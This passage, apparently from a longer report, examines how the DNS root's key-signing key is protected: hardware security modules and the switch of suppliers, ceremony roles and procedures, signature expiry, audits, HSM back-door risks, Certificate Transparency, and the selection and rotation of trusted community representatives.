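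ICANN also argues that if intruders reached the HSMs, its response would be the same at either security level. This holds only if staff notice the intrusion. Stronger hardware would also slow down a thief who had taken a device away, allowing more time for a new trust anchor to reach every resolver, which is a slow process. The lower level is acceptable for devices that stay in guarded vaults, but it makes the root's security depend more on those vaults.

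### Quorums enforced by firmware

An attacker has to steal three shares to get the key of a FROST group with a threshold of three, but each of the DNS root's HSMs contains the whole key. Under ICANN's plan, four signing HSMs and four backup devices received the new root key in 2024, so an attacker who could defeat the hardware of any one of them could get the key without the help of any crypto officers.

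Hardware security modules may still use secret sharing. The Luna, for example, lets its owners split a credential among several iKeys. But secret sharing protects only the credential that unlocks the device, and the firmware still has to keep the key locked until that credential is presented.

Keyholders who use a hardware security module have to trust its manufacturer. The firmware must generate keys that nobody can predict, apply the threshold correctly, keep the key inside the module and erase it when someone opens the case. If the manufacturer made a mistake or added a back door, the keyholders would probably notice nothing unusual at a ceremony. Laboratory tests make mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

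Unlike a purely mathematical quorum, an HSM can also produce RSA and ECDSA signatures, which are awkward to compute jointly, without any messages between keyholders. It can also limit what a dishonest quorum can do. Three FROST keyholders can pool their shares and reconstruct the key, but three people who unlock an HSM get only signatures, unless they can also make a backup.

Organisations can combine threshold cryptography with hardware security modules (HSMs) by keeping each share of a key in a separate HSM. If the HSMs come from different manufacturers, a flaw in one product exposes only the shares stored in it.

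### Published vulnerabilities

In 2025 penetration testers found a way to attack Entrust's nShield Connect XC, a network HSM that consists of a server with a smaller HSM inside. According to Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025), the testers needed physical access and got into the server but not into the inner HSM or its keys. Entrust has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it did issue a software update to block the attack. NIST's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025) records a related flaw that let someone with physical access reach the appliance's internal components without leaving signs of tampering.

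An intact seal is therefore weak evidence that nobody has been inside a device, so owners also need records of who had access to it. An intruder who controls the computer around an HSM may not need to extract the key, and could instead try to change the data that the HSM signs while a legitimate quorum has it unlocked. Customers usually depend on the manufacturer to fix security flaws, so a device becomes riskier once its manufacturer stops supporting it.

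### Backups and the key that protects them

If the only copy of a key is in one HSM, a dead battery can destroy it. The root's operators therefore make backups, but a backup could let someone bypass the crypto officers. On the Keyper, a backup is a smartcard with an encrypted copy of the root key, which a second key, the storage master key, decrypts. Anyone with both could load the root key into a compatible device of their own, so an employee who held the storage master key would need only a stolen card.

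IANA therefore splits the storage master key among seven recovery key share holders, who are also outside volunteers, and requires five of them to recover it. A high threshold suits a key that people need only after a disaster. It makes it more likely that too few holders will be available, which would be a problem for quarterly signing but is tolerable for a backup if existing signatures stay valid long enough.

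Under the policy, staff carry the backups between the two sites in sealed bags. If they lose track of one on the way, they must treat the new key as compromised and never use it. They may not put a key into service until its backups are in storage at both sites.

The Luna clones keys from one device to another and never writes them to a card, according to replies to Will Tubby's *Thales Luna Credentials questions* on a public mailing list. Staff connect both devices to the ceremony laptop for the cloning. Both must have been set up with the same domain key, which takes the place of the storage master key. Thales also makes a backup HSM that can store keys but not sign with them.

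ICANN's plan gave every crypto officer and every recovery key share holder a full set of Luna credentials, including one for the domain key. The threshold is three of seven for the officers and five of seven for the share holders. Three officers' credentials and another Luna could therefore be enough to copy the key without meeting the higher threshold, so the safes and witnesses have to prevent that. The same credentials work at both sites, which ICANN accepted because each officer's safe deposit box key still opens a box at only one of them.

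Cloning can also go wrong by accident, as it did at DENIC, where software created three keys instead of copying one. According to DENIC's *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026), the software then published one of the three public keys, treating them as identical. Staff can catch this error by making a test signature on every device and checking all the signatures against the same public key.

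### The abandoned root key of 2023

The DNS root's first four HSMs went into service in 2010, two in Virginia and two in California. Their batteries were expected to last ten years but were under warranty for only five. Kim Davies (2015), in *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules*, explained that only the vendor could change the batteries and that ICANN did not want key material to leave its facilities. ICANN therefore bought four new devices, the Keyper Plus, with batteries from different production runs so that one bad batch could not disable them all. Because the new devices came from the same vendor, staff could copy the existing root key into them, and resolvers did not need to change anything.

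This was no longer possible when the Keyper's maker, Ultra, left the business. In April 2023, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* announced that production would end without a successor, and that the Keyper could not move a key to another vendor's device. IANA had already planned to generate a new root key that month, for use from about 2025 to 2029, and still did so on 27 April to keep the option of using it. In July, *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone* said that IANA would not yet add the key to the published trust anchors and would probably abandon it.

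CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* attributes the abandonment of the key to HSMs that had reached the end of support. In *ICANN to generate new KSK*, Mitchell (2024) gave IANA's slightly different explanation, that it suspended the process because the supplier "would be exiting the business during the expected lifespan" of the key. The devices still worked, and IANA had bought enough spares to continue for many years, but ICANN did not think it prudent to rely on unsupported devices for longer than necessary. Abandoning the key caused relatively little disruption because IANA had not yet asked anyone to trust it.

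IANA looked for a device that displays what it is doing, keeps its keys for long periods without external power and fits in the existing safes. IANA tested the Luna and a device from Utimaco. It found both suitable but preferred the Luna for its built-in screen and dedicated backup device.

The root's operating rules also had to change. They had required Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, and when ICANN first chose its HSMs, the Keyper was the only viable product that met it. In March 2024, IANA revised its policy to accept devices at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, including those still under review. The Luna was still under review in February 2024, and ICANN assumed it would be certified before the new key came into use.

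On 26 April 2024, staff in Virginia introduced the first Lunas and used them to generate the replacement key (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2*, 2024). They brought the key to the California site in July. The table tracks the devices using IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a list of past and planned events.

| Devices at each site | Introduced | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HSMs 1 and 2 | 2010 | Destroyed in 2019 |
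| HSMs 3 and 4 (Keyper Plus) | 2015 | Destroyed between 2019 and 2022 |
| HSMs 5 and 6 (Keyper Plus) | 2019 to 2022 | Destroyed in April 2026 (Virginia) and August 2026 (California) |
| HSMs 7 and 8 (Keyper Plus) | 2023 to 2024 | Kept for the old root key |
| HSMs 9 and 10 (Luna) | 2024 | In use for the new root key |
| Backup HSMs 1 and 2 (Luna) | 2024 | In storage |
| Backup HSM 3 (Luna) | November 2025 (Virginia) and February 2026 (California) | In storage |

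Staff introduced the third pair of backup devices at ceremonies 59 and 60 and destroyed HSMs 5 and 6 at the next two. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) include the destruction certificates.

The remaining Keypers were still in use after the rollover to the new key in October 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes a log from one of them dated 12 November. IANA cannot move the old key out of the Keypers, and still needs it to reverse the rollover if necessary and to sign the key's own revocation in January 2027. IANA plans to start deleting the old key on 29 April 2027, and to generate another root key and introduce six new HSMs the next day.

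### Depending on suppliers

The company that supplied the DNS root's HSMs announced after 13 years that it was leaving the market. Buying spares only postpones the problem, because their batteries age in storage and nobody may be left to fix newly discovered flaws. The Thales Luna also ties its users to one supplier, since it clones keys only to other Thales devices.

When someone on a mailing list asked what would happen if Thales left the market too, IANA's key manager, Aaron, replied that the company is large and has used iKeys across several generations of products. He also expected the devices to last much longer than any one root key, so that IANA could change hardware whenever it changes keys. The second point is more reassuring because it depends on IANA's schedule and would still hold if Thales stopped making HSMs.

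The root also depends on Thales for its other main key, the zone signing key. Verisign, which operates that key, announced in its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that it would move from the Keyper to a Thales product on 1 July 2025. A serious flaw in Thales's firmware could therefore affect both keys. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) notes that accepting Level 3 devices widens the choice of vendors, but both operators have so far chosen Thales.

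IANA could reduce this risk by keeping a standby root key on another manufacturer's hardware, since resolvers can trust two root keys at once. It would have to run extra ceremonies and publish a larger set of keys. Splitting one key across several manufacturers' devices would be harder. ICANN proposes to move the root to ECDSA, the common signature method whose keys are hardest to split. Ed25519 works with FROST, but the Luna firmware that ICANN assessed in 2024 supported Ed25519 only when running outside its certified mode.

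IANA took three and a half years to change suppliers, from the announcement in April 2023 to the rollover in October 2026. It could take that long because the old devices still worked and it was able to buy more before production ended.

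## The DNS root key ceremony and its audits

When ICANN created the first root key on 16 June 2010, it had to persuade people around the world to accept a key they could not check themselves. ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data, were both American and worked under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. If only their own staff had been in the room, everyone else would have had to take their word that nobody had made an extra copy. An announcement that AFRINIC (2010), the internet address registry for Africa, passed on to its members describes the aim as "widespread confidence" in the signed root among engineers. Participants worked through a detailed checklist on camera and verified the equipment, software and key. CircleID's *First DNSSEC Key Ceremony for the Root Zone Held Today* (2010) describes the same goal of having the internet community trust that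 staff had followed the procedures and stored the key securely.

By 2010, companies that issue website certificates already held key ceremonies, and ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) is still based on a document that Verisign wrote for its certificate business. The designers of the root ceremony gave a formal role to trusted community representatives (TCRs), volunteers from the technical internet community who do not work for ICANN, its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) or Verisign. Staff need the TCRs' credentials to use the key, and IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says that TCRs also vouch to the community that each ceremony went properly.

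No contract obliges the TCRs to do their duties, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). This makes it harder for ICANN to pressure them, but ICANN also cannot make them attend. IANA therefore tries to have four crypto officers at every ceremony, although three are enough. If each has a 5 per cent chance of falling ill or missing a flight, inviting a fourth lowers the chance of a failed ceremony from 14 to 1.4 per cent.

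### Who holds what

The root key is kept at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven crypto officers, and nobody may serve at both. Seven recovery key share holders serve both sites. At each site, visitors pass through several outer areas to reach the ceremony room. A cage off that room contains two safes, one for the HSMs and one for the officers' safe deposit boxes.

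| Role | Staff or volunteer | What the person holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Staff | A guard key, which every safe deposit box needs in addition to the officer's key |
| Internal witness | Staff | Access to the ceremony room and the cage, but only together with a colleague |
| First safe controller | Staff | The combination of the equipment safe |
| Second safe controller | Staff | The combination of the credentials safe |
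| System administrator | Staff | The codes for programming the doors and alarms |
| Crypto officer | Volunteer | The key to one safe deposit box |
| Recovery key share holder | Volunteer | A share of the key that decrypts the backup |

This division of control predates the first ceremony. *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010), a guide from the month before it, already required both the administrator's key and the officer's key for each box. The administrator may not enter the ceremony room without an internal witness, and the system administrator, who could reprogram the doors, has no access to the cage. However, the staff all answer to the same management, which could in principle order them to cooperate. They therefore count as one party against such pressure, much as Sky Mavis's four validators did at Ronin, and the officers are the main obstacle, although staff can force open a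 box if an officer's key is unavailable.

PTI operates the root's key-signing key under a contract from ICANN, and Verisign operates the zone-signing key, which it uses to sign the root's data. The crypto officers approve Verisign's keys a quarter in advance but don't control what Verisign signs with those keys, so they could not stop Verisign from removing a country's domain from the root.

### The story of the seven keys

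Newspapers have often described the officers as a handful of people with the keys to the internet. Business Insider's *The internet is still actually controlled by 14 people* counts seven keyholders and seven backups, and calls the root key a sort of password to ICANN's master database. In September 2026, *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) still had a subheading about a "secret group", although IANA publishes the representatives' names and broadcasts the ceremonies live.

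ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) reports that about fifty people are directly involved in the ceremonies. Of these, 21 come from the community, in three groups of seven. Two groups are the officers for the two sites, and the third is the recovery key share holders.

A crypto officer's key is an ordinary metal key that helps open a safe deposit box containing a smartcard or one of the newer iKeys. Three officers who met in a hotel with their keys could do nothing with them. The smartcards' PIN is published, so it would not stop a thief who had a card, but officers might forget a secret one.

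Recovery key share holders do have cryptographic shares, which they usually keep in a bank's safe deposit box near where they live. Any five of the seven can together decrypt the KSK's backup, but the backup stays in the equipment safes, so they would also have to get into one of the buildings. They would then not need the crypto officers, so they are the closest match to the keyholders in the popular story.

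None of these people can switch off the internet. The quarterly signing would be blocked at one site only if five of its seven officers refused to take part, and IANA could then hold the ceremony at the other site. Blocking both sites would take ten of the fourteen officers, five at each, and IANA could still force open the boxes.

### A ceremony step by step

IANA held ceremony 63 in Culpeper on 12 November 2026 to sign Verisign's keys for the first quarter of 2027. It had scheduled four and a half hours that afternoon. The list below follows IANA's 2022 procedure, which IANA revised in March 2024 before introducing the Luna HSMs. The times come from the file names of the logs IANA published after the ceremony.

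1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign creates a key signing request, a file containing the public keys that it wants signed for the next quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how IANA receives it over a secure channel and stores it. Staff calculate the file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits, and confirm it with Verisign by a separate route, such as the telephone.
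2. On the day, staff escort the officers and witnesses into the building. At least two authorised people must be in the ceremony room at all times, and the same rule applies in the cage.
3. One controller opens the credentials safe. Each officer opens their box together with the administrator and takes out a tamper-evident bag with their credentials. The other controller opens the equipment safe, and staff bring out the HSM, also in a sealed bag.
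4. Participants check that the bags are intact and that their serial numbers match the records from the last time someone sealed them. They then connect the equipment. The log of one HSM at ceremony 63 begins at 18:51 UTC, 51 minutes after the start.
5. Three officers make their credentials available, one after another, and the HSM unlocks.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's request into the laptop. For each set of keys, the software checks a signature made with Verisign's current key, which proves that Verisign has the matching secret key. It also looks for a link to the previous quarter's request.
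7. A representative of Verisign whom the participants know reads the hash aloud, in the room or over a loudspeaker phone. The others compare it with the hash of the file in front of them.
8. The HSM signs the keys, and the administrator copies the result to portable media for Verisign. At ceremony 63, this part began at 19:25.
9. The administrator locks the HSM. Everyone's equipment and credentials go into new sealed bags and back into the safes before anyone may leave.
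10. The internal witness, who has recorded any departure from the script, attests to what happened. IANA publishes the script as planned, the annotated copy, the logs and footage from three cameras.

Reading the hash aloud guards against someone replacing Verisign's file on its way to the ceremony, because changing even one digit of a key would completely change the hash. But the check shows only that the file is the one Verisign prepared. The hash would still be correct if a thief had already stolen the secret key for one of the public keys in the file.

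Ceremony 63 produced four signing logs, which begin within about 14 minutes of one another. The root KSK was in the middle of being replaced, so IANA prepared to go ahead with the next phase, stay in the current one, or back out in either of two ways. The officers therefore authorised more signatures than Verisign will publish.

Signing is a small part of the ceremony. Most of the work is establishing where each object has been since the last ceremony and making sure the next group of participants can do the same.

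Going by IANA's list, a normal ceremony needs at least 13 people if nobody fills two roles. Five of them are not staff: the three officers, an outside auditor and Verisign's representative. Members of the public and journalists can also apply to attend as external witnesses.

### Signatures that expire

The officers' approval lasts for a limited time because IANA's policy allows a KSK signature to be valid for at most 21 days and requires it to expire within 180 days of being made. The ceremony therefore produces a series of short-lived signatures to cover the coming quarter.

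Verisign's request divides the quarter into nine ten-day slots, extending the last if necessary. For the first quarter of 2027, the first signature runs from 1 to 22 January, the second from 11 January to 1 February, and the ninth from 22 March to 12 April. Each signature outlasts its slot by 11 days, which gives Verisign time to fix a problem if it cannot switch to the next signature on schedule.

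The last of these signatures expires 151 days after ceremony 63. If the officers all refused to attend the next ceremony, planned for 10 February 2027, resolvers would be unaffected for another 61 days. The delay gives IANA time to repair equipment or find other officers, but it also means that the officers can't force a quick stop in an emergency by refusing to attend. IANA's procedure requires each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the new quarter begins, and its policy requires IANA to be able to arrange one at 30 days' notice. If a ceremony failed on the last permitted day, there would still be time for a second attempt before the quarter began.

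Signature expiry limits what a thief could do with a stolen Verisign ZSK. The thief could sign false root data, but resolvers would accept it only while a valid KSK signature covered that ZSK. Once the last such signature expired, the stolen key would be useless, with no need to notify resolvers of the theft. A thief who stole the file of signatures from the ceremony would gain even less, because those signatures only approve Verisign's public keys, and the thief would not have the matching private keys.

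Someone who stole the KSK could make new signatures with any dates they liked. The 21-day and 180-day limits are rules for what IANA asks the HSM to sign, so they would not constrain anyone who had extracted the key from the HSM.

IANA's policy also lets staff sign further ahead if there is reason to fear that later ceremonies will be impossible. Both operators must consent and their executives must approve, and staff must keep the extra signatures locked up until they are within the 180-day limit. IANA's list shows that ceremonies 41 and 42, in April 2020 and February 2021, each covered three quarters. Under the usual pattern, the last signature from ceremony 41 would have expired on 12 April 2021, almost a year after the ceremony. While such signatures are in storage, physical security has to provide the protection that the expiry date normally provides, since the officers have already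 given their approval.

### What the records can reveal

Anyone can compare the planned script with the annotated one to look for skipped or added steps, then watch the footage to check whether the annotations are accurate.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Script and internal witness | A step that failed, or that someone skipped or added | A tampered device that behaves normally |
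| Sealed, numbered bags | Someone who opened a bag between ceremonies | A device altered before anyone first sealed it |
| Cameras and live video | Someone who swaps an object or lies about what happened | Events off camera or inside a device |
| Officers and outside witnesses | Staff who ignore an objection or put pressure on others | Technical changes that only a specialist would notice |
| Yearly inventory of recovery shares | A lost share | A share that someone has secretly copied |
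| Annual audit | Missing records, wrong access rights or a neglected control | A threat that no control covers |

The live broadcast makes the later records more reliable. IANA controls what it publishes, so it could in theory cut an embarrassing minute from the archive, but viewers might have recorded the broadcast, and an outside auditor was in the room. The records are useful only if people look at them, and few people outside the organisation are likely to watch all the footage, which came to about 7.5 gigabytes from three cameras at ceremony 63. The footage may still deter an insider, who cannot know in advance which ceremony an expert will examine.

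Between ceremonies, the evidence has to come from the building and its access records. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* includes a procedure for logging every access to the facilities and every operation with the key. These records matter because an attacker would probably act when the room is empty rather than during a ceremony with 13 people and a live broadcast.

Recovery key share holders might not touch their shares for years, so each must prove once a year that they still have theirs. If each holder had a 2 per cent chance a year of losing a share without noticing, there would be a 12 per cent chance that at least three of the seven shares were gone after ten years without an inventory. The remaining shares would be too few to recover the backup. If IANA checked every year and replaced whatever was missing, the chance of losing that many over the same ten years would be about 0.3 per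 cent.

The inventory is much weaker evidence against copying. A holder who opened the bag and copied the card could still present the card. The numbered bag is supposed to show that it was opened, but the holder keeps it alone and off camera for a year at a time. A thief would also need to copy the cards of four more holders, who live in different places, and then obtain the backup.

### What the annual audit covers

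An independent accounting firm audits the KSK operation every year. IANA's *Audit Programs* lists three principles that it applies.

- Availability means that the system was ready for use as agreed.
- Processing integrity means that the work was complete, accurate, timely and authorised.
- Security means that the system was protected against unauthorised access.

Under these principles, auditors might ask whether a former employee's badge still opens a door, whether someone approved a change to the signing software, or whether the records of a ceremony are complete.

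The sixteen consecutive audits without exceptions cover the whole period from 15 June 2010, the day before the first ceremony, to November 2025. IANA announced the latest, which covers the year to November 2025. Internal witnesses also use the word "exception" for a departure from a ceremony's script, such as a failed card or a jammed safe. A ceremony can have several of these and still pass the audit if staff dealt with them according to the rules.

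ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023 gives the auditors' opinion on an assertion by ICANN's own management that its controls were well designed and had worked throughout the year. It is a SOC 3 report, a type written for the general public that leaves out the results of each test. Readers therefore can't tell how thoroughly the auditors examined any particular control.

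Sixteen clean reports are strong evidence against persistent carelessness but weak evidence against a single skilled theft. Suppose an audit has an even chance of catching a certain kind of lapse. If the lapse had occurred every year, the chance of sixteen clean reports would be one in 65,536, so the record nearly rules that out. If it had occurred in only one year, the auditors would have had an even chance of missing it. ICANN also pays for the audit, which gives the auditing firm a reason to keep its client happy, although the firm would risk its reputation by overlooking something obvious in such a public operation.

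Verisign has a separate audit, which Grant Thornton carried out for calendar year 2025. Both audits are necessary because the KSK audit does not establish that Verisign looks after the keys that the ceremony approves.

### What witnesses cannot see

These records cannot rule out a back door in the HSM, because the witnesses see only the people and the outside of the equipment. This matters most when the key is created, since an HSM might generate keys that appear random but that its maker can guess. Something close to this happened by accident with chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that the chips had for years been generating RSA keys with a hidden pattern, which made many of the keys feasible to break. The chips had passed official security certification. No witness could have seen the flaw,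 but the researchers found the pattern in the public keys without needing to open a chip. Outsiders can run the same kind of test on the root's public key. They would find a known pattern or a crude mistake, but a well-designed back door could produce keys that pass every test.

A device might also leak a good key through its signatures, but the root's RSA signatures prevent this because the padding DNSSEC uses allows exactly one valid signature for each message and key. Changing even one bit to send a hidden message would make the signature invalid, which anyone could detect with the public key.

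ECDSA, to which ICANN proposes to move the root, does not have this advantage. Since h and r in its formula, z = (h + r·s)/k, are public, anyone who knows the nonce k can find the key s:

s = (z·k − h)/r

A tampered HSM could generate nonces that its maker can predict. The maker could then calculate the root's private key from one published signature, and that signature would pass every check. Deriving each nonce from the private key and the message by a fixed rule would prevent this, but outsiders cannot confirm that the HSM followed the rule without knowing the key. IANA could sign the same message on two HSMs that use the same key and rule, then check that the signatures match exactly. This test would be convincing only if the HSMs came from different manufacturers, and the root's new HSMs all come from Thales.

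An attacker could also tamper with the laptop's software. While the HSM is unlocked, the software could show everyone the correct hash and have Verisign's keys signed as planned, but also get the attacker's own key signed, which would take less than a second.

The ceremony has several safeguards against tampered laptop software obtaining an extra signature. IANA publishes the laptop's operating system with its hash, so specialists can examine what is supposed to run. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) documents how the signing software handles requests. The laptop has no network connection, so an extra signature would have to leave the room on the portable media, among files that staff and auditors can inspect. The HSM's log could also expose an extra operation, although the log's file name suggests that a computer recorded it through a serial port. If that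 computer was the same laptop, the tampered software might have been able to edit the log.

In acceptance tests for new HSMs, staff compare the serial numbers of the device and its bag with information that the manufacturer sends separately. This would reveal whether someone had swapped the device in transit. IANA published a script and video of one such test with the ceremony 63 materials. The comparison would not detect a device that the manufacturer had compromised, because the manufacturer would confirm that device's serial number.

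The ceremony therefore mostly protects the key from secret copying by anyone except the device manufacturer. Without it, an employee might simply copy a backup, whereas an attacker now has to compromise a device or its software beforehand, make it behave normally in front of experts, and get the result out of the room. A government that controls or has infiltrated a supplier could still do this. Even if witnesses saw nobody copy the key, they cannot prove that no copy exists.

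### Public logs that expose misuse

Certificate Transparency, by contrast, makes misuse visible after it happens. It covers the certificates that tell a browser which public key belongs to which website. Many organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue these certificates, and browsers generally accept one for any site from any authority they trust. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, and someone used one to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. Google engineers then designed a system of public logs.

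1. Before a certificate goes into use, the authority submits it to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours.
2. Major browsers refuse certificates that come without enough of these promises, so an attacker who avoids the logs ends up with a certificate that is of little use.
3. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers them all. Changing any entry would change that final hash. To prove that a certificate is among a million entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 hashes, because doubling one entry 20 times gives just over a million.
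4. With a similar short proof, the operator can show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. This is what makes it append-only: the operator can add entries but cannot remove or rewrite any without failing the check.
5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates that they did not request.

A dishonest operator could still show a victim one version of a log and everyone else another, so people who watch the logs also need to compare the final hashes they received.

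Public certificate logs work when someone monitors them. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested. Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities at the time, had issued it during a test. The Croatian authority Fina later issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public resolver, without Cloudflare's permission. The first dated from February 2024 and was in a public log, but Cloudflare's own monitoring had not alerted it, and it learned about the certificates only in September 2025, when other people pointed them out.

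Neither approach can replace the other. A log does not stop a thief from making a false certificate, and the damage may be done before anyone reads the entry. The root ceremony makes theft difficult, but its records cover only what happens at the two sites. Someone with a copy of the KSK could use it elsewhere without appearing in those records. They could send forged root data to a few victims while everyone else received the real data. The victims' resolvers would accept the forgery because they check whether a signature is valid, not whether IANA has published it.

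A public log of root signatures would be tiny, since Verisign needs only about 36 signed sets of keys a year. The hard part would be getting resolvers worldwide to reject any signature missing from the log. Resolvers would also need a trustworthy copy of the log operators' public keys, which raises the same problem as distributing the trust anchor.

Researchers can do part of this today without changing any resolvers. Anyone can get the genuine signed key sets by querying the root. If a resolver ever received a different set with a valid KSK signature, and that set was not one of the unused alternatives from a ceremony, the signature would prove that someone had misused the key. But somebody would have to save a copy of the set before it disappeared from the resolver's cache.

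## Replacing keyholders while keeping the key

The people who guard the root key change jobs, fall ill and retire while the key stays the same for years. Of the fourteen crypto officers ICANN chose in 2010, only Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius still serves, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. No officer changed from 2017 to 2021, but eleven of the fourteen posts changed hands between 2022 and 2025, including all seven at the Virginia site. Robert Seastrom gave up one of the Virginia posts in 2025 after 15 years.

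None of these changes required a new root key, because an officer's credential stays in a safe when the officer leaves. Keyholders who have a cryptographic share are harder to replace, because a share is only a number and they may keep a copy when they leave.

### How IANA chooses and retires representatives

Anyone may volunteer by sending IANA a statement of interest. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, sound judgement, an understanding of the DNS and willingness to serve unpaid, with strong technical knowledge secondary. People from PTI, ICANN or Verisign are still ineligible. In 2010 the exclusion also covered people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010). The US government gave up its oversight of IANA in 2016.

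Successful candidates pass a background check and usually join a pool of backups, who must be ready to fill a vacancy immediately. IANA now lists twelve backups. Ten of the thirteen backups chosen in 2010 took a full post, though John Curran did not do so until 2024. Twelve of the 21 current representatives were already on ICANN's lists in 2010, so the turnover has brought in fewer new people than the dates suggest.

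Crypto officers have no fixed term, but IANA may retire anyone who has served for more than five years, starting with whoever has served longest. If several have served equally long, it prefers to retire those who have attended the fewest ceremonies, then those who have been absent longest. Three officers, all at the California site, are now past five years. Recovery key share holders have no term limit, and three of the original seven still serve.

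IANA retires at most one officer at each regular ceremony, so that newcomers can learn from experienced colleagues. With four ceremonies a year, replacing all fourteen officers this way would take about three and a half years. The limit also slows down an operator that wants more compliant officers, because forcing three to retire at one site would take three ceremonies, spread over a year and broadcast live. But the limit does not apply to resignations, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) lists the replacement of two California officers at once.

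### The 2014 review

These rules came from a public consultation after the first 14 ceremonies. Until then, the representatives had served indefinitely and paid their own travel costs or found a sponsor. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) asked whether representatives should have term limits, and whether paying their expenses would make them less independent of ICANN.

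The lack of funding had already kept people away from ceremonies. Moonesamy (2014) wrote in *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* that he had missed the February 2012 ceremony because he could not pay for the trip. Gudmundsson (2014) pointed out in *ICANN TCR consultation* that an officer whose employer paid would lose that funding if they changed jobs. The commenter McTim objected in *Funding for TCRs* (2014) that self-funding meant most applicants came from a small, self-selected set of technical bodies.

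There was less agreement about who should pay. Reid (2014), in *Comments on TCR Review*, called the idea that expenses could compromise a representative "absurd and quite frankly insulting". Moonesamy and Gudmundsson noted that ICANN paid its auditors and still regarded them as independent. Levy (2014), responding to the consultation in *A response to*, insisted that the money not come from ICANN and wanted to prevent sponsors from choosing which representative they supported. Daniel (2014), in *Dnssec public comment*, suggested UNESCO as a funder.

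The comparison with auditors proves little, since auditors' fees raise the same doubt about independence. But an economy flight and a cheap hotel give keyholders little reason to favour whoever pays for them. If keyholders had to pay their own travel costs, the posts would go mainly to people with wealthy employers or short journeys, which would also make the group less independent.

Reid and Gudmundsson both suggested terms of five to seven years, with staggered departures. Linton, himself an officer, thought rotation would guard against complacency (*Comments on TCR model*, 2014). In *At-Large Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing* (2014), ICANN At-Large, which represents individual internet users, reported support both for term limits and for keeping the existing keyholders indefinitely. It asked that anyone serving indefinitely keep disclosing conflicts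 of interest, to prevent capture by a single interest.

An intruder who opened three officers' bags between ceremonies could use the credentials inside to unlock an HSM. Kolkman (2014), in *Comment to TCR DNSSEC Keysigning*, calculated that five of the seven officers must inspect their bags to rule this out, since that leaves only two unchecked. If only four officers attend each ceremony and the same three miss two in a row, tampering could go unnoticed for a year. With two ceremonies a year and four officers at each, all seven bags get a yearly check only if no more than one officer attends both.

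*IANA Update to the ccNSO* (Davies, 2014) announced in June 2014 that ICANN would fund participation and introduce term limits. ICANN began reimbursing expenses that year. It now offers flights, a hotel and 300 dollars for incidental costs, according to ICANN's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*. IANA may retire an officer after five years but does not have to, so the term limits are softer than announced. Gudmundsson became an officer in 2014 and is still one, well past the seven years he had proposed. IANA may also dismiss an officer who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year.

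### An operator that chooses its own witnesses

IANA thus selects the people who check its work, arranges their travel and decides when to retire them. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* argues that recognised leaders of the technical community make the system easier to trust. Such people have reputations that do not depend on ICANN, which they would damage by covering up a fault. IANA publishes their names and countries, so outsiders can judge its choices. The seven officers at each site are currently listed under seven different countries, which makes it harder for one government to put pressure on a quorum.

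However, IANA keeps its discussions of candidates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whom it passed over or why. An operator could weaken the checks without choosing corrupt officers, simply by preferring agreeable people, who are less likely to interrupt a ceremony with an awkward question. Moonesamy warned in 2014 that ICANN might act against an officer whose honest assessment did not suit it. He has outlasted all his original colleagues, so he evidently did not lose his post over this criticism, though one case is weak evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute.

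The arrangement works well against mistakes and a lone dishonest employee, because IANA also wants the officers to catch those. It is weaker against ICANN's own management, because ICANN chooses the officers. Outside bodies, such as the regional address registries, could each appoint some of them instead. These bodies might favour their own people, but ICANN would no longer choose every officer.

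### Handing over a credential or a share

A retiring crypto officer attends a final ceremony to hand the credentials over to a successor, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. If the officer has secretly copied the metal key, the copy is useless outside the guarded room.

Eleven people have filled the seven recovery key share holder posts since 2010. Each holder keeps a smartcard outside the building. If a successor takes over the same card, any copy the previous holder made still contains a valid share. The card and the copy count as only one of the five shares needed, but a thief could now get that share from either person.

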